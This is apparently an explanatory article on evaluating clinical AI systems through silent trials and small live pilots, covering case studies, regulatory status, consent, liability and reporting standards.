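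A disappointing result is easy to judge leniently when nobody has set a requirement. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay in Great Ormond Street Hospital in London for more than three days. The model was correct for 88% of past cases, but for only 78% of 1,052 admissions during a six-month silent run. The error rate had nearly doubled, yet the researchers describe the silent results as consistent with the earlier ones.

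The requirements can also take into account how serious the errors are, since two systems with equal sensitivity are not equally safe if one misses mild cases and the other misses fatal ones. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* describes a Dutch plan to assess how badly an algorithm's mistakes about blood cultures could have harmed patients. The hospital will use the result to decide whether to put the algorithm into live use. The plan uses past records, but a team could grade the errors from a silent trial in the same way.

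### A kidney model that flagged everyone

The clearest published example of what a silent trial can catch comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. Many cases resolve without treatment, but others need surgery. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which kidneys are obstructed, which the researchers defined as eventually needing an operation.

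On past records, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. The silent trial ran from August to December 2020, and a separate research team recorded the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

The researchers first suspected that the model performed poorly because the new patients were different. The new infants were younger, 35 weeks old on average compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But when the researchers gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, the AUROC rose only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After they saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the model again, the AUROC was 0.85.

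No clinician comparing the two sets of images would have expected the file format to matter so much. A retrospective check would have missed the problem because all the old images were in the old format. In a live clinic, the model might have led doctors to order invasive tests for infants who didn't need them.

The team might have found the fault on the first day by exporting a few of the original scans again through the new route and comparing the new scores with the original ones. A weekly count of flagged patients would also have helped, because a system that flags everyone is obviously broken even before anyone knows the outcomes.

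The researchers had used the first silent trial to repair the model, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. They retrained the model on the old and new images and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was 0.91. This is the figure to trust, but it doesn't mean that the model was ready for use. Specificity was 54%, lower than in the original test. Of the 711 kidney images in the second trial, 75 showed obstruction. The model would have flagged about 73 of those and more than 290 images that didn't, so only about one flag in five would have been correct.

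Kwong and colleagues also report that sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup, which they take as support for the model's safety. However, the second trial included only six images of obstructed kidneys in girls. The model detected all six, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

### A mortality model with too many false alarms

Live data can also force a hospital to use a weaker version of a system than the one it tested. Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, studied a model that predicts which surgical patients at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) will die in hospital. The original model used 58 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.925. The live version used 32, because each input needed its own connection to a data store with limited capacity.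 Some inputs were also unusable in live use, such as the procedure code, which was not available until after the operation. Clinical data reached the model only every six hours, so a patient could deteriorate and keep the old score until the next update.

The live version had an AUROC of 0.874 according to the paper's abstract, or 0.870 according to its results section. Some of the decline was probably due to the different mix of patients rather than the missing inputs. The original test included outpatients, who rarely die after surgery, while the live study covered only inpatients at the larger of UCLA's two hospitals.

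Even a seemingly good AUROC, such as the model's 0.87, gives little indication of how many alerts would be false. During the live period, about 18 in every 1,000 operations ended in death. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity (85%) and specificity (75%), the model would flag about 15 of those 18 patients and about 245 who survived. The positive predictive value was 5.8%.

A precision-recall curve makes this problem easier to see. It plots *precision* (positive predictive value) against *recall* (sensitivity) as the threshold moves. The area under the curve is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores the share of patients who have the event, which here is less than 0.02. The UCLA model scored 0.111, about six times better than guessing, but on average only one flagged patient in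 nine died.

Before surgery, anaesthetists already rate each patient's general health on a simple scale, the ASA physical status. As a predictor of death, this rating had an AUROC of 0.814 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.103. A hospital paying for the model would want to know that it was clearly better than the rating on AUROC but hardly better on the precision-recall measure, which reflects false alarms.

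Wingert and colleagues chose a threshold for live use partly because it flagged a manageable number of patients each day. This is reasonable as long as the team also reports how many deaths the model misses at that threshold.

Most of the study was not strictly silent. From March 2022, flagged patients appeared on a list that an anaesthetist was asked to review. If these reviews saved some patients, the model would have appeared less accurate than it was, because those patients' high scores would count as false alarms. The effect was probably small. Mortality among high-risk patients did not change significantly, and anaesthetists reported extra steps in only 35 cases, although they completed fewer than one survey in ten.

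### A language model that looks for side effects

Silent trials also work for systems built on large language models, though someone usually has to read the notes to establish the right answer. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system for patients who take immune checkpoint inhibitors. These cancer drugs cause immune side effects in up to 40% of patients, and doctors often record them only in free text. The system searches clinical notes for six of these side effects, including inflammation of the heart, lungs and liver. For each one, it reports whether the problem is current or past, how severe it is, whether the clinician blamed the drug and how certain the clinician was.

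The researchers tested the system in three phases at one health system in Boston. In the first, they ran it on 263 old notes that experts had labelled. They measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is high only when both are high. The F1 was 0.92 for detecting a current side effect and 0.66 for assigning the exact grade of severity. The 0.92 somewhat overstates how well the system finds side effects, because it averages the scores for finding a side effect and for correctly finding none, and the second task is easier when most notes mention no side effect.

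In the second phase, the silent trial, the system processed 884 new notes from May to July 2025, shortly after clinicians wrote them. Its F1 score was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

The F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.72 measure different things, so they do not show that performance fell. The 0.92 covers only whether a current side effect was present. The 0.72 comes from the silent run, whose figures pool three kinds of label: severity reduced to present or absent, the clinician's view of the cause, and the clinician's certainty.

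The same paper has a better comparison. When the system judged whether the clinician blamed the drug, its F1 score on the old notes was 0.92 for current events and 0.94 for past ones, but it was 0.77 in the silent trial. For certainty, the score fell from 0.93 or 0.94 to 0.80. The decline therefore seems real, though its exact size is uncertain. Gallifant and colleagues attribute it to newer note templates and a wider range of patients and writing styles. The system's severity grades matched the human review in only 62% of the notes.

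In the third phase, 17 research staff labelled 20 old notes, some with the system's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and the share of notes in which staff graded all six current side effects correctly rose from 19% to 26%. Staff also agreed with one another much more often, but they may have been accepting the same suggestions. None of the participants was a doctor treating the patients, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone received treatment sooner. The three phases therefore support using the system to help research staff review charts, but provide much less evidence about relying on it to warn doctors.

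### What published silent trials leave out

These examples are unusually informative. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, searched three databases for silent trials reported between 2015 and 2025. Of 891 articles, 75 met its criteria. Researchers used different names for silent trials, gave different reasons for running them and reported different things, so their results are hard to compare.

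The great majority of the studies reported technical measures such as AUROC, sensitivity and predictive values. Far fewer reported checking the outputs against what clinicians on the spot found to be true, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. This gap is serious because a silent trial that compares live outputs with a billing code has all the faults of that code, even though the data are new. Researchers also paid relatively little attention to the intended users or to patients. Kwong and colleagues, by contrast, surveyed 44 families during their trial and found that 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care.

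No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international group called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is developing some. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) present the group's argument that hospitals lack evidence about how well and how safely systems work on their own patients, and whether they work equally well for different groups of patients. A silent trial can supply some of this evidence without affecting care. It also lets a hospital choose a threshold, test data security and find out whether its computers and staff can support the system.

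Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, wants silent trials to become mandatory. The argument is strong for systems that influence urgent or dangerous decisions, because other hospitals' results could not have revealed a fault like the one in Toronto. It is weaker for low-risk software, and a rule covering all software would most burden small hospitals with few engineers. They might run token trials that report little beyond an AUROC, which the review suggests is already common.

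### What silence cannot test

Because nobody acts on the outputs, a silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would notice an alert, believe it or respond well, or whether patients would benefit. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise notes that a silent trial can measure how fast and reliably the software works, but not whether pathologists would finish their reports sooner.

A silent trial can set an upper limit on some benefits. Suppose the system flags 40 of 50 patients with sepsis, but doctors had already started treating 30 of them when the alert would have appeared. The alerts could have led to earlier treatment for at most ten patients, and fewer would have benefited if nurses overlooked some alerts or earlier treatment made no difference. If that limit is too low to justify the false alarms, the hospital can stop before the system affects anyone's care.

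The system's measured accuracy may change after it goes live, because staff who act on its alerts can prevent some events and can order tests that reveal others.

### When a hidden output suggests danger

In a silent trial, the system may score a patient as being at very high risk of sepsis while the treating doctor, who cannot see the score, is about to send that patient home. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that silent use complicates informed consent and equipoise, the genuine uncertainty about which option is better that normally justifies a trial. The next section covers the consent rules, but researchers need a plan for such patients whatever those rules require.

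The main argument for keeping silent is that the output is not yet reliable. With a positive predictive value of 5.8%, as at UCLA, researchers who passed on every high score would raise about 16 false alarms for each flagged patient who went on to die. They would in effect be running a live pilot without its safeguards. Patients in a silent trial also receive the same care they would have received without it.

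This argument weakens as evidence for the system accumulates. If half of the flagged patients have a treatable emergency, leaving the scores unread for another six months is hard to defend. A silent trial should therefore last only as long as it takes to answer the questions it was designed for.

The situation is different once a qualified person has looked at the case. If a radiologist reviews the system's outputs and sees a probable tumour that the original report missed, the evidence is the radiologist's own reading of the X-ray. The radiologist should tell the treating team, as any doctor would after noticing an error. A monthly review may find a suspected tumour while it is still treatable, but it would be far too late to warn about sepsis.

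Some teams avoid the problem by making it impossible to act on what the system finds. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in the UK's National Health Service in which the researchers anonymised all the data, reviewed the outputs afterwards and took no action for individual patients. This protects privacy and prevents the untested system from affecting care. But if nobody can link an X-ray to a patient, the reviewers can't alert a patient whose cancer they discover. Because a delay of weeks matters in lung cancer, it seems better for someone outside the research team to hold a key linking the records to the patients.

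The decision also should not depend on who happens to be looking. *A Just Standard* discusses the similar problem of abnormalities that researchers notice by chance in brain scans. It argues that if each researcher decides how to respond, similar borderline cases will have different outcomes, and that a data scientist is unlikely to have the expertise to recognise an abnormality. *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research* (Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues, 2020) also lists the duty to monitor adverse events and intervene as one of the dilemmas that machine learning raises for researchers.

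The protocol should state who may see the outputs, how soon they will look and which findings require action. It should name a clinician outside the study who can check an urgent case and contact the treating team. Whenever the clinician contacts the team, the researchers should record it and analyse the results with and without that patient, because the warning may have changed the outcome the system was predicting.

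## Approval, consent and the legal status of a pilot

Before clinicians can see a system's outputs, the hospital has to settle four questions: whether the system is a medical device authorised for the planned use, whether the pilot counts as research, who must consent or be told, and who is responsible for any harm. The order matters because the system's status as a device affects which research rules apply, and those rules largely determine who has to consent.

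### Is the system a medical device in the United States?

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software qualifies only if it meets all four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings and continuous glucose readings.
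- It works from medical information of the kind clinicians exchange when they discuss a patient, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to health professionals, not to patients, and does not direct them to a specific action.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads medical images therefore remains a medical device. So does software for urgent decisions, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives the example of software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm.

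A small change in the software's purpose can determine whether the FDA enforces the device rules. The FDA does not intend to enforce them for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The first version still fails the third condition because it gives one specific output, but the FDA has chosen not to act against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

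These categories follow risk only loosely. The FDA lists summaries of patient data as an example of software that can fall outside device regulation, yet a summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill a patient. If a vendor is right that its product is not a device, no regulator had to review it, so the hospital's own testing matters more.

If the system is a medical device, the team should compare its authorised use with the pilot plan. For example, clearance to move suspicious chest X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue does not cover labelling X-rays as normal for an emergency doctor.

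A hospital studying a device that isn't authorised for the planned use usually has to follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational Device Exemptions* (2024). These rules cover clinical investigations of a device's safety and effectiveness, but generally exempt studies of a cleared device within its cleared use. A study that could pose a serious risk to participants needs FDA approval before it begins, according to *Medical Devices*, from Stanford's institutional review board (IRB, the US name for a research ethics committee). A lower-risk study needs no FDA application, but the College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #40 Research Studies Involving Investigational Medical Devices* lists the duties that remain, including ethics approval, informed consent, monitoring and record-keeping.

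### The rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients is generally a medical device and needs a CE mark before its maker can sell it. A hospital can usually pilot a CE-marked system within its intended purpose without applying to run a clinical investigation. A study meant to support a first CE mark, or a new purpose for a marked device, needs an application to the national authority, ethics review and informed consent. The rules for other device studies depend more on national law, but these studies still need ethics review and consent.

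The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties, but the main ones for medical devices have been postponed to 2 August 2028, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026). The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the vote of 16 June that postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. From August 2028, device makers will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the device rules. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the European Commission can limit the AI Act's application where the device rules contain similar requirements.

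Article 60 of the AI Act lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. The article originally excluded medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the proposal to include them, and Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the political agreement of May 2026 included them. For the systems it first covered, the article requires an approved testing plan, registration, informed consent and a way to reverse or disregard the outputs, and it normally limits tests to six months. Since medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and medical device law, a hospital with an Article 60 plan may still need a clinical investigation.

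In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software. A developer that wants to study a device that lacks the required marking must normally notify the agency and obtain approval from a research ethics committee. Hospitals in England must also assess and document the clinical risks of health software before it is put into use, under the NHS standard DCB0160.

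The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a "regulatory sandbox" in which it works with developers to find out how well current rules fit their products. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes the second phase, which involved seven technologies, including one for clinical note-taking. The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) reports that 51 had applied. Few hospital pilots will therefore go through the Airlock, and acceptance into it does not authorise a vendor's product. The Airlock's findings do not change the rules either. The MHRA states on the page for its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* that the report is not formal guidance.

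### Is the pilot research or quality improvement?

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Quality improvement aims to make local care better. If a pilot is only quality improvement, the federal rules require neither ethics review nor consent.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives examples of the difference between quality improvement and research. A group of hospitals that adopts a procedure known to reduce prescribing errors, then checks whether errors fall, is doing quality improvement. A quality improvement project may also be research if it introduces an untested clinical intervention partly to gather scientific evidence about how well it works. Many AI pilots look more like the second example, because the hospital wants to find out whether the system works on its wards.

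According to HHS, a plan to publish is not enough to make a project research, and a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish. Many people nevertheless treat the intention to publish as the test. A National Academies publication records one speaker's view that internal projects fall under the research rules if the team means to publish generalisable results. Plans also change, and the University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance (QI/QA)* requires ethics review when an investigator decides to expand a local project into a research study.

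The safest course is to ask the ethics board for a written decision on whether the pilot counts as research before it starts, rather than leave that decision to the pilot's leaders. The board's answer determines only whether the federal research rules apply. If the system is an unauthorised device and the pilot investigates its safety or effectiveness, the FDA's investigational rules can apply whatever the hospital calls the project. The UK similarly distinguishes research from "service evaluation", which does not normally need review by a research ethics committee.

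### The dispute over the quality-improvement label

Hospitals often label pilots of language tools as quality improvement. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, 80 clinicians in Hawaii volunteered for a three-month pilot of software that drafts clinical notes, and local research officials exempted it from ethics review as quality improvement. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital project in which use of the tool was optional. The hospital's ethics committee classed the project as a "practice study", which let the hospital put the tool into live use without a formal trial protocol and revise it based on experience.

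The Hastings Center's *Quality Improvement Methods in Health Care* makes the best case for light oversight. Hospitals have to change constantly, and patients benefit when staff measure the effects of those changes. Staff who are improving a service need to adjust their method every few weeks, but a research protocol fixes the method in advance. Ethics boards also interpret the rules differently, so a low-risk project at ten hospitals may face ten reviews with conflicting results.

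The same briefing describes a safety checklist that hospitals introduced in 103 intensive care units in Michigan. It listed five proven steps, such as washing hands before inserting a catheter, and bloodstream infections fell by up to 66% over 18 months. An ethics board at Johns Hopkins had classed the project as exempt research. After an anonymous complaint, federal officials decided in 2007 that the investigators should have obtained approval at every hospital and consent from staff and patients, although it is hard to see how consent to steps such as handwashing would have protected anyone. The hospital association suspended the work, and the officials retreated after a public outcry.

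Everyone already knew that handwashing and the other four steps worked. Hospitals rarely know this about an AI system, which may be wrong in ways that nobody there has yet seen. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* argues that hospitals should have to get ethics approval for experimental and innovative uses. Its example is a chatbot that obtains patients' consent to surgery. The treating surgeon might first review every conversation, then only flagged ones, while researchers compare the chatbot with the usual process.

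Whether a pilot is labelled research or quality improvement also affects patients at other hospitals. Teams often register research trials publicly before they begin, but nobody expects them to register quality improvement projects. Suppose ten hospitals pilot a system that makes no difference to patients. By chance, outcomes improve during two of the pilots, and only those two hospitals publish. The next hospital to search the literature will find two successes and no failures. A local review that looks only at risks to the hospital's own patients will miss this harm to patients elsewhere.

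The sensible compromise is to judge a pilot by its risk. Nancy Kass, in the same National Academies publication, proposes basing oversight on the moral concerns an activity raises instead of on whether it meets the definition of research. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose matching the review to an AI project's maturity and its potential effect on people. Quality improvement then seems a reasonable label for a tool whose errors staff can easily catch, but a poor one for a system that guides urgent treatment. A hospital that uses the label can and should still register its plan and publish the results, good or bad.

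### Who has to consent or be told?

If a pilot is research, informed consent is the default. HHS allows an ethics board to waive consent when the risk is minimal, the waiver would not harm patients' rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform patients afterwards. This wording comes from guidance that predates the 2018 revision of the research rules, as OHRP's *Quality Improvement Activities FAQs* notes. The revision added the condition that researchers who use identifiable data must show that anonymous data would not be sufficient.

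A silent trial often meets the conditions for waiving consent because nobody's care changes and the main risk is to privacy, but a live pilot is harder to fit. Whether a device study needs FDA approval depends on whether it poses "nonsignificant risk", which is not the same as "minimal risk", so a study can avoid an FDA application and still need consent. The EU's device rules have no comparable general waiver for low-risk studies.

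Readers of published studies should check what a consent waiver covered. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports on Korean hospitals that introduced a warning system on their wards. The hospitals' ethics boards waived consent because the researchers used only routine data for a retrospective analysis. That is a sound reason to let the researchers study the records, but it does not address whether patients should have known about the system during their stay.

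A hospital that does not need research consent can still tell patients about the AI system, through a notice at admission or a line in the discharge letter. Sometimes the law requires disclosure. A California law passed in 2024, for example, requires a disclaimer on clinical messages written by generative AI unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. To be useful, a notice must state what the system does, whether a person checks its output and whom to ask about it. A notice does not count as consent, because a patient who reads it may have no way to decline.

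Clinicians can be study participants too. Under the federal definition, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through interaction or intervention, or obtains identifiable private information. So nurses may be participants in a study that records how often each of them overrides an alert. The participants analysed in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with AI on written cases, were 70 physicians who gave consent before they enrolled.

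The Hastings Center's briefing argues that staff consent should not be necessary when the only risk comes from information about job performance, since employers assess performance anyway. However, employees may reasonably object to a safety pilot that is also used to appraise them. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a pilot that a health system ran partly to address union concerns about new technology. Participation was optional and not a condition of employment. A hospital can also reduce the problem by keeping individual results from managers.

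### Who answers for harm?

In the United States, ordinary negligence and product liability law applies to most AI pilots. A clinician must give reasonable care whatever the system recommends. The hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for how it chose, configured and supervised the system. The maker can be liable for a defective product, and 510(k) clearance generally does not protect it from such claims. It is still uncertain how courts will divide the blame when a clinician follows a plausible but wrong output.

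The hospital's legal position is worse if it uses the system outside its authorised purpose, because the vendor can then say that it never offered the product for that use. It is also worse if the hospital ignores a known fault. If a silent trial found that 4% of scores arrived late or not at all, and the hospital went live without a fallback, a lawyer will find that result in the hospital's files. The risk of creating such a record is no reason to avoid testing, since a hospital that never tested may also have been negligent.

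US federal research rules do not require hospitals to compensate injured participants. When a study involves more than minimal risk, the consent form only has to explain whether compensation is available. In the EU, clinical investigations of devices must have compensation arrangements. Under Article 60 of the AI Act, the developer is also liable for damage during a real-world test, to the extent that existing liability law provides. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In the UK, NHS indemnity usually covers negligence by hospital staff but not injuries that were nobody's fault.

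Before the pilot begins, the contract should state who pays if the software is defective, and the insurer should confirm in writing that it covers the planned use. The hospital needs to keep each output and the software version that produced it, or nobody will be able to reconstruct what the clinician saw.

### What the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI ask for

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). Under the guidance, hospitals should put people in charge of AI, assess risks and bias, protect patient data and train staff before adoption. Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025) stresses that people with technical experience should fill the key roles. 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance*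 adds that hospitals need policies on local validation. After adoption, hospitals should keep monitoring quality and voluntarily report safety events.

*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as voluntary for hospitals, though the National Law Review expects it to influence future accreditation. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification. Any healthcare organisation may apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certificate concerns how an organisation manages AI, so it is not evidence that a particular system is accurate or safe.

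Some hospitals already sort systems by risk before evaluating them. Dyrda (2026), in *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*, reports that UChicago Medicine does this with every AI submission.

### Two tools taken through the four decisions

Suppose a US hospital wants to pilot two products. One is a language model that summarises a patient's record on one page for the admitting doctor and links each statement to the original entry. The other recommends an insulin dose to the ward nurse before each meal, and the FDA has not authorised it.

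| Decision | Record summariser | Insulin dose recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Device status | Probably not a device | Almost certainly a device, so the investigational rules apply |
| Type of project | Quality improvement is defensible for a local pilot | Research, with full ethics review and probably FDA approval first |
| Consent and notice | Notice to patients; doctors choose whether to use it | Patients' consent; nurses' consent if the study analyses their decisions |
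| Harm | Mainly the hospital and its doctors, unless the product is defective | Hospital, clinicians and maker, with a plan for injured participants |

The dose recommender fails the FDA's conditions because it gives a specific treatment instruction when the nurse has little time to check it. The FDA classifies a similar insulin calculator for patients as a device, partly because it supports time-critical decisions. An excessive dose can cause a seizure or death within hours, so an ethics board is unlikely to consider the risk minimal.

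The summariser's legal status is less secure because new features can change it. A feature that reads the patient's scans would make the product a medical device. A feature that suggests diagnoses from the written notes might stay outside device regulation, but only if the doctor can check the basis for each suggestion and the clinical decision is not urgent. The hospital should therefore reassess whether the product is a device whenever the vendor adds a function.

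The summariser's legal status could also be different in England, where NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats software that uses generative AI to summarise as likely to be a medical device. If the FDA cleared the dose recommender for hospital patients, a pilot within that clearance would generally be exempt from the investigational rules, and the hospital could argue that the pilot was quality improvement. That argument would be weak if the clearance rested only on past records, because nobody would yet know what happens when nurses act on the recommended doses.

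## Setting up and running a small live pilot

A live pilot is the first stage at which the system's mistakes can reach patients, so the team has to learn what it can while few patients are exposed and staff are watching closely. These precautions also make the pilot less like ordinary use. A system that caused no harm when used on selected patients, with a doctor checking every output, may cause harm once the hospital uses it on other patients without those checks.

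Suppose a hospital pilots the one-page record summariser from the previous section for ten weeks on two medical wards, where 20 doctors use it for 600 admissions.

### Wards, patients and users

A suitable ward has enough eligible patients to produce results within weeks and enough experienced staff to catch mistakes. A ward that is short of nurses or about to change its records software is a poor choice, because nobody could tell whether the summariser had caused a problem. Running the pilot on two wards costs more than running it on one, but if the summariser works on only one of them, the hospital finds out before buying it for twenty wards.

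Volunteers are the easiest users to recruit, and they put up with early faults, but the pilot should also include doctors who did not ask for the system and some who work at night, when there are fewer colleagues to consult. Seniority matters too. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), 17 of the 22 radiologists who tried a language model for seven days were residents, doctors still in specialist training. Their ratings may not predict those of senior colleagues, who probably have less use for a drafted conclusion.

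The radiologists could use only ten fixed prompts, one for each planned task. This kept their experiences comparable and discouraged them from trying the model on untested tasks. It also means the pilot provides no evidence about what would happen if they could write their own prompts.

At first, the team may reasonably exclude the patients for whom a mistake is most likely or most dangerous. The summariser pilot might exclude people transferred from other hospitals, because their records are often incomplete. The team should count the excluded patients and record the reason for each exclusion. The results won't apply to these patients, but someone will want to use the summariser for them after adoption.

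### Supervision and stop criteria

The right amount of supervision depends on how quickly a mistake could do harm and whether the user could see it. An admitting doctor can follow a link from each statement in the summary to the original entry, so it may be enough for the team to review a sample of summaries every week. With the insulin dose recommender from the previous section, a doctor or pharmacist should confirm each dose before the nurse gives it, since a review the next morning would come too late.

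Supervision can hide the system's errors. If a pharmacist corrects a dangerous dose, the patient is fine and the outcome data look good, but those data reflect the combined performance of the system and the pharmacist. The team should therefore log every correction as a system error, and reduce supervision in steps as corrections become rare.

A *stop criterion* is a condition, set in advance, for halting one use of the system or the whole pilot. For example, a doctor would discard a summary that contained another patient's details. The whole pilot might halt if even one such summary appeared, if a summary might have contributed to a patient's serious harm, or if more than 10% of the reviewed summaries contained a serious error. Any doctor or nurse should be able to pause the pilot, and someone other than its leader or the vendor should decide whether it resumes.

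### Whether to include a comparison group

Vasey and colleagues treat a comparison group as optional at this stage. An early study mainly assesses safety and fit, and is usually too small to detect a difference in effectiveness given how much patients and users vary. Researchers planning a later trial can often estimate the likely effect from existing data on usual care. In most pilots, a control group of 50 patients would add cost without producing a reliable result.

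A baseline from doctors' own work is still useful for judging a model's errors. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, though not in a live pilot. Errors with a high potential for harm appeared in 3.1% of one model's records, 2% of another's and 0.8% of the doctors' own. The models did worse than the doctors, but the doctors would also have failed a standard of no errors at all. The summariser team could get a similar baseline with little work by grading 100 of the doctors' own admission notes from before the pilot.

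A pilot without a comparison cannot show that the system improved anything. At Stanford Health Care, 11 physicians on one unit spent ten weeks using an AI system that drafts the account of a patient's stay for the discharge summary. Stanford (2026) reports that using the tool was associated with lower burnout. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The time saved was small and not statistically significant. The drafts may have helped reduce burnout, but a quieter rota or the novelty of the project could have produced the same fall.

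### Whether to change the system during the pilot

Experts developing the DECIDE-AI guideline disagreed about whether researchers should change an AI system during a study. Changing the system midway through a comparative trial can make the results impossible to interpret. But Vasey and colleagues point out that researchers running an early pilot are often not trying to reach a firm conclusion about effectiveness, so they can improve the system during the pilot if they do so safely and report the changes openly.

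A good compromise is to update the system at fixed times. The team records faults for three weeks, the vendor repairs several at once, and the team runs the new version on a standard set of past cases before any doctor sees it, because a repair can cause a new fault. For example, if the vendor instructs a one-page summariser to list every allergy, it may leave out something else to fit the page.

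The team should leave the system unchanged for the final weeks. If the hospital last changed the summariser after week six, only about 240 of the 600 admissions were a test of the version it would adopt. The contract should also require the vendor to announce its own updates, because a vendor can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name or screens.

### Training and fallback

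Before the pilot, users need to learn what the system is for, which information it does not receive and what its typical mistakes look like. The silent trial supplies real examples of those mistakes, which are more useful than a vendor's demonstration. The training should be no more extensive than what the hospital can later offer everyone. If the pilot doctors get a half-day workshop and the other doctors get an email, the pilot's results may not apply to the other doctors.

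Staff also need to know how to tell when the system has failed and what to do when it has. On a screen that shows only alerts, a patient whose score never arrived looks the same as a patient at low risk, so the screen should show when no score is available. Staff continue their usual checks throughout the pilot so that nobody depends on the system. The team can test the fallback by switching the system off for a shift.

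### What DECIDE-AI covers

DECIDE-AI, the checklist for reporting early live studies, has 27 items, of which 17 are specific to AI and ten would suit most kinds of study. Four subjects bear most directly on safety:

| Subject | What researchers report | Example from the summariser pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and errors | How they defined and looked for errors and harm; how often each error occurred, its apparent cause, whether anyone could correct it and how it might have affected patients | Missing allergies, traced to a data feed |
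| Human factors | How usable the system was, judged by a recognised method, and how users' performance changed with practice | Time to find a fact in the first week and the tenth |
| Modifications | Each change to the system, when and why they made it, and how results changed afterwards | New version after week six, with errors before and after |
| Human-computer agreement | How often users agreed with the system, why they departed from it and when it changed their minds | Statements that doctors deleted or corrected, with reasons |

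The items on harm include indirect harm, such as the delay to one patient when a nurse leaves to answer a false alert about another. Agreement figures are easy to misread. If doctors accept 95% of the system's outputs, the system may be very accurate or the doctors may have stopped checking. The team can find out which only by comparing the outputs with the right answers.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist, and Vasey and colleagues state that following it does not indicate that a study's methods were sound. A team that never examined how users learned can satisfy the item on user learning by saying so and giving a reason. Reviewers sometimes score studies by how many items they report, as in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, but a complete and honest report of a dangerous system could get a full score. The checklist also omits users' trust in the system, because the experts who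 developed it knew of no accepted way to measure trust.

Even basic safety reporting is rare. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) applied DECIDE-AI's safety items to 11 studies that compared AI decision support with usual care or older software. Only two had specified safety outcomes in advance, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the system or overrode it. The safety information they did report was mostly about technical malfunctions and side effects that people reported unprompted.

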